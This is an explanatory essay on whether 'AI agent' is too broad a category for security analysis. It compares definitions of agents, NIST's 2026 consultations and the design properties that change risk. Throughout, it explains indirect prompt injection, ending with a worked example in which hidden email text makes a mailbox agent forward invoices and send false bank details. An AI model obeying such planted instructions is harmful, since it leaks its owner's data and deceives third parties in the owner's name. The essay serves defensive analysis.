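# Is "AI agent" too broad a category for security analysis? How agent architecture and identity can be classified

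## How the dispute over the term arose

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to answer mail, write code, buy goods and investigate security alerts. Agents take very different forms. One is a browser plug-in that reads the page the user is viewing and clicks on their behalf. Another is a microservice that calls a language model to do its work. A microservice is a small back-end program that does one job for other programs over a network. A third is a robot that turns a model's output into movement.

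One complaint about the term "AI agent" is that it covers all three systems. A security analyst who knows only that a system is an AI agent knows almost nothing about what could go wrong, because the risk depends on how the system works and on whose authority it acts. Defenders of the term usually reply that the three systems can be analyzed together because they share the component that causes the new trouble, a model whose choices an outsider can influence. The disagreement gained practical importance in 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began gathering material for guidance on agents as a class.

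### An email assistant as an example

Both sides use the same basic vocabulary, and an assistant with access to someone's mailbox is enough to explain it.

The model at the centre of the assistant receives text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or send anything by itself, so it depends on the scaffold, the ordinary software around it, which keeps a record of the task and gives the model a set of tools. A tool is any function the model can call, and this assistant has three, which search the mailbox, read a message and send a message.

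Suppose the user asks for the total of the March invoices. The scaffold passes the request and descriptions of the tools to the model, which produces a call to the search tool. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then uses the longer text to produce a call to read the first invoice. This loop of acting and observing continues until the model produces an answer instead of another tool call. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, draw the same loop in a flow diagram and note that the agent may fetch tools and resources for the model several times. Agents are useful because nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, but for the same reason a reviewer cannot read the code and list what the program will do.

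Before choosing defences, an analyst writes a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, through which entry points, and what the analyst trusts without checking. For the assistant, the contents of the mailbox and the power to write in the user's name need protection. The attacker could be anyone who knows the user's address, and the entry point is the inbox. The analyst also marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The important one here is where the text of an incoming message enters the model's input, next to the user's request.

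That boundary is weak because the model receives the stranger's words and the user's words as one body of text. A stranger can send a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the March invoices to an outside address. When the assistant opens the message during its normal work, the model may treat the instruction as part of its task and call the send tool. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup by two Technology Policy Institute analysts of comments to NIST, identifies it as the consensus choice for the leading threat.

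A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a security failure. The developer of the assistant could screen incoming mail for suspicious instructions, have the user approve every outgoing message, or keep a log that shows afterwards what happened. The scaffold could also block anything sent to an address outside the user's contacts. This rule holds whatever text the model produces, whereas screening works only when it detects the attack.

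Authentication and authorization, two much older controls, help less than one might expect. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that requester may do. When the assistant forwards the invoices, the mail server confirms that its credential is valid and that the account may send mail, so the server sends them.

### Two requests from NIST

The first request came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. CAISI treated agents as one class, a model plus scaffolding and tools, and asked only about systems whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded chatbots and systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer, unless someone had set them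 up to act autonomously.

CAISI also set aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in a login mechanism. It asked about risks that come from the model: attacks through the data it trains on or reads, backdoors planted in it, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

This scope matters to the dispute because setting aside ordinary software risks and looking only at what the model contributes makes a browser plug-in and a robot look more alike than they do to an engineer who has to secure one of them. NIST still asked how threats vary with the model's capability, the scaffold, the tools, the deployment method, the hosting and the use. It acknowledged that not every threat applies to every agent system and asked how to assess a particular system. In a question about the parties with which an agent interacts, CAISI listed web services, machinery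 and bystanders separately because practice may differ between them.

Respondents with little time got a list of nine questions to answer first. The list included the question about assessing a particular system but omitted those about how threats vary and how the effectiveness of controls varies. According to the index that Wallsten and Oh Lam compiled, Perplexity, Palantir and Lockheed Martin did answer the question about how threats vary by number, while OpenAI answered only three other parts of the same question. Many filers answered the whole question in general terms, so one should not make too much of this, but the list did steer attention towards what agents have in common.

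The second request came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. This request was narrower than the first and covered how organisations should identify, authenticate and authorize agents and log what they do. Two of its opening questions bear directly on the complaint. Booth and colleagues ask how AI agents differ from other software agents, and how agentic architectures differ from the microservices architectures that firms already run. If the architectures differ little, a firm could manage many of its agents with the identity standards it already applies to its services.

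The NCCoE also set a different boundary for its project. It limited the first phase to enterprises, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they reach, and deferred the problem of outside agents from untrusted sources. Its three candidate uses are office work, security operations and software development. They do not include robots, and a plug-in that someone installs at home would have to wait for a later phase. NIST's announcement, *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents* (2026), was broader than either request. It describes AI agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", a definition that also covers an ordinary spam filter. Within four weeks, NIST had used the term for at least two classes of system with different boundaries.

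### The responses, and what NIST did next

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted over 80 comments on the CAISI request that they considered "substantive", but the docket numbers in their index run past 500, so the full set was probably much larger. Some respondents had to explain the term itself. Anthropic (2026), for example, began its filing by explaining what it meant by AI agents. Perplexity's filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), focused on the computing environment and argued that many existing mechanisms suit an older environment of tightly scoped and largely predictable programs.

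In May, NIST published its own account of the CAISI responses as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concern about these threats holds back adoption. Commenters also broadly agreed that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need to be adapted.

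This is limited evidence for the common category, because CAISI had asked for threats "unique" to agents, as distinct from traditional software, and the respondents made that comparison. Someone could agree that a browser agent and a robot both differ from a payroll program and still think that the agent and the robot have little in common.

Industry meanwhile kept using the common approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) sorts security practices by an agent's layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture, the harness (roughly, the scaffold) and the tools. Sorting practices this way presupposes that different agents have the same layers, though the layers may differ a good deal from one agent to the next.

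NIST's NCCoE turned the comments on its concept paper into a series of posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened the series on 27 August with a list of bad habits, among them people handing their own passwords to agents. If the mailbox assistant's owner did this, the mail server could not tell the two apart. The post comes close to the complaint about the term where it states that the infrastructure on which an agent runs "greatly impacts the ways in which agents can be identified, authenticated and authorized". It contrasts agents that run on a person's own machine, under that person's account, with agents in the cloud. It also treats consumer agents as harder to manage than enterprise ones because an enterprise has little or no control over their identity.

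In September, NIST (2026) completed a more general part of the groundwork by announcing final guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let a program use a service, from theft and misuse. The second post in the agent series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the ten tenets cover both enterprise and consumer agents, and that how strictly an organisation applies them should depend on where the agent runs, what it can reach and how much harm its transactions could do. This is a compromise of sorts, since NIST keeps one list for all agents and leaves the people who apply it to account for the differences between them. The NCCoE plans demonstrations in both enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide.

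The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments on its concept paper through an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The February concept paper uses the term "software and AI agents", while the later project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "software and SI agents", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Biometric Update attributes the new wording to a September 2026 executive order that binds federal agencies. Both documents describe these agents in almost the same way, so the new name does not narrow the category.

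### What would follow if the complaint is right

Critics of the term argue that an agent's security risk depends mainly on its architecture (its parts, how information flows between them, and which part decides what happens next) and its identity (whose authority its actions use). Because the systems called AI agents differ widely in both, the critics conclude that no single security analysis can serve for all of them, and that analysts should first sort them by architecture and identity.

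If this is right, each kind of system needs its own threat model. Some practitioners already work this way. In the talk *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, Onofri (2025), security lead at the web standards body W3C, lists "AI in the Browser" and "Web AI Agents" as separate threat models among those he edits. Both concern the web, so classifying systems this way could easily produce many more classes than the three in the complaint.

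Controls would have to differ as well. The mailbox assistant can ask its owner to approve each message, but no one could approve every request to a microservice that handles thousands an hour, and a log cannot undo an injury caused by a robot. Tests would also have to differ, because a buyer could not treat the assistant's good score on resisting injected emails as evidence about a robot that reads signs through a camera, even if both ran the same model.

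The stakes are partly commercial. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect negligence suits, government purchasing and insurance to use a voluntary NIST standard as their benchmark, and they warn that codifying one architecture would favour firms whose products already match it. On that view, a single standard written for office assistants could leave a robot maker paying for controls that do not fit its machines. But splitting the category would give small developers more rules to read, and if indirect prompt injection works in much the same way against a plug-in, a microservice and a robot, three groups of specialists would each have to discover it and pay for their own defence.

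## What counts as an AI agent

Computer scientists had much the same dispute in the 1990s, when the agents were mail filters, information gatherers and small mobile robots. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions from a textbook, several research groups and companies such as IBM and Apple. They found no general agreement on what an agent is or how it differs from any other program, and they suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its writer had in mind. The same is probably true today, since a company that sells language models and a committee that writes standards for all of AI start from different examples.

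### The textbook sense and the 1996 paper

The broadest definition in the collection came from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: a Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, such as a motor or a screen. Franklin and Graesser objected that, read loosely, this definition includes every program. Even a payroll program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig may not have seen this as a problem, since they offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

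Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails two of these conditions. Its output does not normally change what it reads next month, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as the user types might qualify. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent when someone turns off the lights, so whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on its environment.

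A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it reads the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it reads next. They accepted this result as a risk of proposing any definition, and conceded that their class was "too large to be useful as is". They kept the broad definition and added properties, such as learning or the ability to move between machines, to define smaller classes for particular purposes.

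Franklin and Graesser noticed that people use "agent" both for one who acts and for one who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. They based their definition on the first use, because anyone who acts in another's place must also act. Their definition omits IBM's earlier requirement that agents work "on behalf of a user or another program". Most later definitions omit it too. This matters for security because an analyst can't use these definitions to tell whose authority a system uses, which is one of the two properties that critics of the term care about most.

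### The ISO/IEC definition

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies for technology, ISO and IEC, defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts in pursuit of its goals. The definition does not require the agent to use AI, and it does not refer to the vocabulary's separate entry for "AI system". A thermostat therefore fits the definition, and so does practically any robot, because ISO/IEC defines a robot as an automation system that performs tasks in the physical world by sensing its environment.

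The ISO/IEC definition uses "automated" rather than "autonomous", which has a very different meaning in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. An automated system works without human intervention under specified conditions, as a dishwasher does. An autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Hardly any product on sale would meet that description. Most people who write about agents use "autonomous" to mean something much closer to ISO/IEC's "automated". An engineer who read NIST's phrase "autonomous actions" in the ISO/IEC sense would conclude that NIST had asked about almost no existing products.

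Writers who adopt the ISO/IEC definition often have a narrower class of systems in mind. *Agentic AI*, from the connected-device standards body oneM2M, quotes the definition and then describes agentic AI systems as using foundation models (large general-purpose models) that break problems into steps. A thermostat meets the quoted definition but does not fit that description.

### Workflows and agents

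Once language models could call tools, developers had to decide how much of a program's course the model should control. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls all such programs "agentic systems" and divides them into workflows and agents, a distinction that many developers now use. A workflow runs models and tools along a path that a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent the language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Schluntz and Zhang add that agents are typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment at each step.

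A program that prompts a model to write marketing copy and then to translate it is a workflow, even if nobody supervises it. The mailbox assistant is an agent, because no programmer decided how many messages it would read before answering. Both are built from calls to a model that has access to tools, memory or retrieved documents. Schluntz and Zhang think one such call is enough for many applications. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and they warn that errors can compound.

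The distinction between workflows and agents is clearer than most, but some systems are still hard to classify. In one pattern in the guide, a central model splits a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. Schluntz and Zhang list this as a workflow, although the programmer decides only that the task will be split. The central model decides what the parts are, and in a coding task it may decide how many files to change. One could reasonably call this an agent, since the two classes differ in how much of the process the code fixes, which is a matter of degree.

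In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the guide, Willison praises it for stating a definition and keeping to it. His main complaint about "agents" is that most people who use the term seem to assume everyone shares their definition. This causes trouble with the word "agentic" too. Anthropic uses "agentic systems" for a wider class than agents, while NIST, in its January request, uses "agentic AI" as another name for AI agent systems. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents working together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. A lone mailbox assistant is therefore agentic in Anthropic's and NIST's senses, but it is not the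 kind of system the joint guidance focuses on.

### NIST's two wordings

The January request defines AI agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions" that affect real-world systems or environments. Under this definition, each system contains "at least one generative AI model" and a scaffold that gives the model tools to take various "discretionary actions".

The definition requires a generative model, meaning one that produces new content such as text or images, so it excludes thermostats and most industrial robots. "At least one" allows for systems in which software coordinates several sub-agents. The clause about scaffolding and tools excludes a model on its own. "Discretionary" is the hardest word to interpret. It presumably means that the model has some choice about what to do, but NIST does not define it or give a minimum amount of choice. NIST states in the notice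 that people can deploy these systems with little or no human oversight, but does not make this a condition, so an assistant whose owner approves every message can still be an AI agent system.

The rule about lasting changes outside the system limits the scope of NIST's request and is not part of its definition of an agent. The distinction matters for an assistant that searches the web and writes a report without altering anything. The assistant appears to fit the definition because it plans, uses tools and chooses what to look up, though one could argue about whether a search affects an environment. Either way, it is outside the scope. A reader who mistakes the scope for the definition would exclude the assistant for the wrong reason and might conclude that it has no agent security problem, even though hidden text on a web page could still distort its report.

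NIST's February announcement is much less specific, describing agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". All software uses data and algorithms, so that phrase excludes nothing. Almost anything a program does is a task, even if it changes nothing outside the program. "Software systems", taken literally, excludes a robot's body. That leaves "autonomously", which the announcement does not explain. If it means only that no person carries out the steps, the description covers most programs that run on a server.

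The concept paper behind the announcement is narrower. In it, Booth and colleagues describe systems that can make decisions autonomously and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Their agentic architecture takes in instructions, dynamically acquires more context from other resources based on those instructions, processes the results, potentially takes some action, and returns a response. Because action is optional, the web research assistant qualifies, although the January request would exclude it.

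A chatbot that retrieves documents also matches most of this description, because it takes a question, fetches relevant passages, processes them and replies. Booth and colleagues had to exclude such systems by name. Perhaps they meant the word "dynamically" to separate the two, on the view that an agent keeps choosing what to fetch as it works while a simple chatbot looks things up once, but the paper does not say so.

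### Seven systems under six definitions

The differences are easier to see in specific systems. A thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature. A scheduled script emails a sales report every night. A chatbot looks up passages in a staff handbook, passes them to a model once, and shows the answer. A browser extension gives a model the text of the current page and carries out the clicks the model selects, until the task is done. A microservice sends each customer complaint to a model, which picks one of four queues, and ordinary code files the complaint there. A factory robot welds seams with conventional control software and uses a camera to correct its position. A second robot receives its movement commands from a language model, which gets descriptions of what the robot's camera records.

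The table uses the loose reading of Russell and Norvig's words and is based on the assumption that "autonomously" in the announcement means that no person carries out the steps. The column for NIST's request combines the definition with the limits on scope.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | ISO/IEC | Anthropic | NIST request | NIST announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
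| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if digital |
| Scheduled script | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that retrieves documents | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Browser extension driven by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microservice that calls a model once | Yes | No | Unclear | No, a workflow | Unclear | Yes |
| Factory robot without a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Its software only |
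| Robot steered by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its software only |

Thermostats and factory robots count as agents under the older definitions but not the newer ones. Russell and Norvig, Franklin and Graesser, and ISO/IEC define an agent by what it does as seen from outside, regardless of the mechanism inside. Anthropic and the January request require a generative model. This requirement makes the newer definitions more useful for security, because an attacker who reaches a model's input may be able to redirect the system to any action its tools allow. By contrast, someone who fools a thermostat by holding a hair dryer to it can at worst turn the heating off.

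Franklin and Graesser exclude the script for the same reasons as the payroll program, because tonight's email does not affect tomorrow's sales figures and the script does nothing between runs. When discussing IBM's definition, they asked whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would count as independent, but left the question open. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the script's classification depends on whether reading a database counts as sensing an environment. The announcement includes the script because it can run without anyone at the keyboard.

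For the chatbot, the disagreement is about what counts as an action. Its reply influences the user's next question, which is its next input, so it arguably meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition. But they also expected an agent to work without anyone feeding it input, and the chatbot waits for its user. Anthropic would treat it as a single call with retrieval, which is simpler than a workflow or an agent. NIST's request leaves it out, but a developer could bring it into scope without changing the model by adding a tool for filing holiday requests and a loop in which the model could use it.

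The microservice is the hardest case because "discretionary" can reasonably be read in two ways. One reader could say that the model exercises discretion because it picks the queue, and another that it only supplies a label, because a programmer fixed all four outcomes and wrote the code that does the filing. A customer could write a complaint that tricks the model into choosing the wrong queue, so the service has a mild form of the weakness that worries people about agents. Under Anthropic's distinction, the service is clearly a workflow because its path is fixed in advance. It would be an agent if it could query several databases in whatever order the model chose.

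With the two robots, it is unclear where the agent ends. The announcement's term "software systems" covers a robot's control program but not its arm, which is the dangerous part for someone standing next to it. NIST's January request lists machinery among the things agents interact with, so one could read it as placing the arm outside the agent too.

The working definition of an AI agent, in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out, gives nearly the same results as the January request. It includes the extension and the robot steered by a model, and excludes the thermostat, the script and the factory robot. It is unclear whether the microservice qualifies, because picking a queue may not count as choosing an action.

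### Vagueness and breadth

People who complain that "AI agent" is a useless term often confuse two faults, vagueness and breadth. A term is vague when people who know all the facts about a case still cannot settle whether the term applies. It is broad, in the sense that matters here, when the things it covers differ so much that knowing the term applies to something tells you little of what you need to know. A term can be broad even when it is perfectly clear what it covers.

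A category can be useful even if its border is vague. Suppose a fire inspector has to sort the buildings in a town. "Tall buildings" is a much more useful class to the inspector than "buildings with an odd street number", even though only the second has an exact border. People could disagree about whether a six-storey building is tall, but a forty-storey tower clearly is, and rules about stairwells and lifts make sense for all the clear cases. The odd-numbered buildings include both a chemical warehouse and a nursery school, so the inspector could not write one evacuation plan for them. Whether a category is too broad also depends on its purpose, since odd numbers may be just what someone delivering leaflets on one side of the street needs.

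Franklin and Graesser recognised that their definition was both vague and broad. They expected it to fail in borderline cases because real-world concepts "yield fuzzy categories", and they called the resulting class too large to be useful. They did not present the breadth as a result of the vagueness, and it isn't one, because a thermostat, a bacterium and a school teacher are all clear members of the class.

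Vagueness and breadth cause different difficulties. If a regulator applied a rule to all systems that take "discretionary actions", the term is vague enough that the company running the complaint service would not know whether the rule covered it, and might have to pay a lawyer to find out. Breadth causes a problem that a lawyer can't fix. The makers of the browser extension and the language-model robot would know that the rule covered them, but it might require them to ask the user before each action, which suits a purchase in a browser and makes no sense for a robot correcting its grip many times a second.

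A sharper definition helps the company with the complaint service. One could, for example, define an AI agent as a system in which a generative model's output can determine which of several tools the software calls next, at least twice within one task. This wording is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles the difficult cases. It excludes the chatbot and the microservice, which calls a model only once. The web research assistant and Anthropic's task-splitting pattern qualify if they use their tools this way. The browser extension and the language-model robot both clearly remain in the class, and a microservice that investigates failed payments by querying one system after another would join them. Classifying a system this way still doesn't establish who can write into the model's input, whose credentials the system holds, or whether anyone can undo what it does.

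A definition can also make a category narrower. NIST's requirement of a generative model excluded thermostats and conventional robots, and the systems that remained had more in common. The requirement helped because the excluded systems lacked a particular weakness, and it would have helped even if the border of the category had stayed blurred. Sharpening a border is therefore different from narrowing a class, although one sentence in a definition can do both. A drafter could narrow the term further, for instance to agents that run in a browser under the user's own login. A single threat model might suit that class, but the robot and the microservice would then need classes of their own, which is what the critics wanted.

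The industry's account suggests that breadth is the more serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that the term has no settled definition and offers a working description, in which an agent pursues goals with external tools "on behalf of a user". That phrase restores the part of the word's meaning that Franklin and Graesser set aside, though it is a rather poor fit for a back-end service that works for other programs. The brief then describes conversational assistants, browsing agents, coding agents and custom agents built by other developers, and says that they differ substantially in architecture and therefore in the security controls they need. All four clearly fit the working description and all four are software, so these differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the definition and excluded robots.

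Franklin and Graesser's method of adding properties to a broad definition is still a reasonable way to deal with this, but a security analyst would have to choose properties that change what an attacker can do. Franklin and Graesser were trying to help researchers describe their programs to one another. They listed nine properties, four of which every agent has by their definition. The other five are whether an agent communicates, learns, moves between machines, acts without a script, and has a believable personality. These give 32 possible combinations, but two agents with the same combination could still differ in who can send them text and in what their credentials allow.

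## Architecture: which design choices change the risk

To sort agents by what an attacker can do with them, an analyst can start with seven architectural properties: who decides the next step, whether strangers can write into the input, what the agent can read and change, whether it has a lasting memory, what separates it from other systems, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how many agents work together. Most of these matter because a language model cannot reliably tell an instruction from text it is only supposed to process.

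### Why models mix up instructions and data

Databases used to have much the same problem. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types as their name into a database command, the visitor can type part of a command instead and make the database run it, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers learned to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after this attack because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

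Nobody has found an equally clean fix for language models. Perplexity's filing to NIST, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, explains why. Developers divide a model's input into roles, such as "system" for their instructions and "user" for the person's request, and train the model to give some roles priority. But the application marks the roles only with formatting or special tokens (tokens are the words or parts of words that a model processes), then joins everything into one sequence. The model has only learned that certain markers usually have priority, and nothing in its structure prevents low-priority text from steering the output. Role boundaries are therefore "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee".

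Other effects of training weaken the convention. Models give extra weight to recent text, and developers train them to be helpful and to comply with the latest request. Studies reviewed in the filing also found that tone and structure often influence a model more than the official order of priority, so a model may well be more likely to follow an email that sounds like an order. Newer models follow the order of priority more reliably, but most of the tests used conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to answer in capital letters.

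### When injected text can do harm

If designers cannot rely on the model to ignore injected text, they have to limit what the rest of the system lets happen when the model follows it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states that after an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Injected text can cause a harmful act only if it reaches the part of the system that chooses actions, that part can call a tool able to do the harm, and no independent check stands between that part and the tool. Preventing any one of these conditions blocks the act, even if the model always follows injected text.

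"Decides" has to include choosing an action's details as well as the action itself. An assistant that doesn't choose whether to send an email can still do harm if a stranger's text determines the recipient or the wording.

A check is independent if the injected text cannot influence it. A rule in the scaffold that allows mail only to the user's contacts is independent, because ordinary code compares the addresses. A second model that screens emails for attacks is at best partly independent, since an attacker can try to write text that fools both models. Screening also produces false alarms. If one email in 10,000 carries an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every attack. The user's approval is independent in principle, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

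*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a check that comes close to full independence. A separate planner receives only the user's instruction, so no email can alter its list of the actions the task should need. The system compares the agent's attempted actions with that list. However, a later stage allows unlisted actions that show no malicious intent, so that honest mistakes do not stop the work. That stage has to judge intent, and an attacker can try to fool it.

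### The seven properties

If programmers fix the sequence of steps in code, injected text cannot add a step, though it can still corrupt the model's output within a step. The strictest design in the catalogue by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is the action selector, in which the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results of those actions. A shop's chatbot built this way might fetch the link to a customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Malicious web pages cannot influence it because the model never reads them. When the model chooses the steps instead, any text it reads may redirect it to any of its tools.

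An agent that reads only what its owner wrote is not exposed to indirect prompt injection. Few useful agents are this restricted, and developers can easily overlook some of the places where an attacker can insert text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, planted instructions in file names, settings files, terminal output and archives as well as in ordinary documents. The risk also seems to depend on how much of the input an attacker controls. In *AgentDojo* (2024), an older benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the tasks built around the messaging service Slack, probably in part because attackers there controlled much of what the tools returned.

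Many tasks only require an agent to read data, while most attacks require it to write, so removing write permissions can reduce the risk. *AgentDojo* uses this difference in a simple defence called a tool filter. The model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data, and the scaffold switches off the rest. An assistant asked to summarise emails would keep the reading tool and lose the sending tool. The filter reduced attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%, compared with 47.7% with no defence for an attack that addressed the user and the model by name. It fails when nobody can choose the tools in advance, and in the 17% of test cases where the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. A "read-only" tool can also leak data if it requests web addresses because, as Willison points out, an attacker can have the model put stolen data in the address.

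Memory that lasts across tasks makes delayed attacks possible. An injected instruction could tell the agent to do nothing until the user gives it a task with the tools the attack requires. Filtering the tools for the current task would not stop this. Memory can also cause problems without an attacker, since an agent that stores a wrong fact may act on it for months. Wiping the memory after each task prevents the delayed attack, but the user then has to repeat their preferences.

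Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach but does not prevent the hijacking. Developers often run an agent that controls a desktop inside its own virtual machine, with few privileges. Perplexity's filing describes a weaker arrangement in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, where plug-ins run in the same process as the component that routes all messages and so inherit its privileges. Hosting an agent in the cloud adds exposure to the network, while hosting it on the owner's premises makes it more exposed to insiders and configuration mistakes. Even good isolation cannot stop a leak through a permitted channel, such as when an agent with proper access to a salary database puts the salaries in a chart.

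Reversibility affects how much damage an attack does more than how likely it is to succeed. The mailbox assistant's owner can recover a message from the trash but cannot recall one that has reached a stranger. A developer can make some actions reversible, for instance by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes, but this helps only if someone notices the attack in time. Recovery can also cause damage, since an agent that replays its last steps after a crash may pay the same bill twice.

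Adding agents can raise or lower the risk. Perplexity's filing describes agents that exchange work through shared folders and memory, so one can trigger another's actions without a clear chain of authorization. An attacker who hijacks a weak agent may be able to use it to give orders to a powerful one. But splitting one agent into two is also among the best defences, provided that the agent that reads text from strangers has no dangerous tools and can send only a narrow kind of message to the agent that has them. An analyst can therefore learn very little about the risk from the number of agents without knowing what each can read, do and pass on.

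### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few developers will draw up all of this for every agent, so two short rules have become popular. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch the owner's secrets and send them out. The trifecta applies the general condition to theft. Untrusted content supplies the text that reaches the model, and access to private data and an outside channel together make up the tools that can do the harm. Willison does not trust commercial products that screen for attacks, because catching 95% of them is not good enough in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three at once. This is difficult with a mailbox, which inherently has all three.

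The trifecta covers only data theft. It misses other harms, such as a hidden instruction to delete the inbox, which an agent can follow without communicating externally. Meta's broader *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval.

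Meta applies the rule to an example in which an attacker wants an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. One version of the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Another runs in a test environment with no real data. A third reads everything but can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs during a session if the switch blocks the attack.

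The version with trusted recipients shows a weakness in the rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider nearly the same restriction and point out that an attacker may want to reach a colleague. An email from the user's own account could ask a co-worker to approve a security request or ignore an alert, which would achieve the attacker's goal without any data leaving the company.

In other cases the rule is too strict, because it applies whether code or the model makes the decisions. A fixed workflow that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and sends a standard reply has all three properties, even if code chooses the recipient and the wording. Under Meta's rule, it would need the same supervision as a free-running agent with the same access.

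The test's result also depends on what counts as "sensitive". A robot that reads signs through a camera and moves boxes processes untrusted input and changes the physical world, but may hold no private data. If its motors do not count as a sensitive system, it passes the test even though it can injure someone. The test also covers only one session, but an instruction stored in memory can carry over into the next.

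Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that users may confirm warnings without thinking. Neither rule covers flaws in the software around the model. Perplexity's filing cites an attack on a locally run agent in which one click let the attacker run code on the machine without involving the model.

### One malicious email in three designs

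Suppose the owner of the mailbox assistant asks it to email their accountant the total of the March invoices. A stranger has sent a message that looks like a March invoice but contains hidden instructions to forward all the invoices to an outside address and to tell the accountant that a supplier's bank details have changed. Suppose also the worst case, in which the model obeys whatever it reads.

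In the fixed workflow, code searches for the March invoices and passes them one at a time to a model, which must return the amount due. The code rejects anything but a number, adds up the amounts and sends the total to the accountant's stored address. The hidden text reaches the model, but the model has no tool for sending messages, and the code discards any sentence about bank details. The stranger can still make the total wrong, though he could do much the same by sending a convincing false invoice, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observe of a similar design.

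The narrow output protects the owner as much as the fixed steps do. If the programmer had asked the model to write a covering note, the false bank details could have reached the accountant under the owner's name.

The free-running agent is the original mailbox assistant. After opening the stranger's message, it forwards the invoices to the outside address, then emails the accountant the correct total and the false bank details. The mail server accepts both messages because the agent's credential is valid, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized. The owner sees that the accountant has received the total and has no reason to look further.

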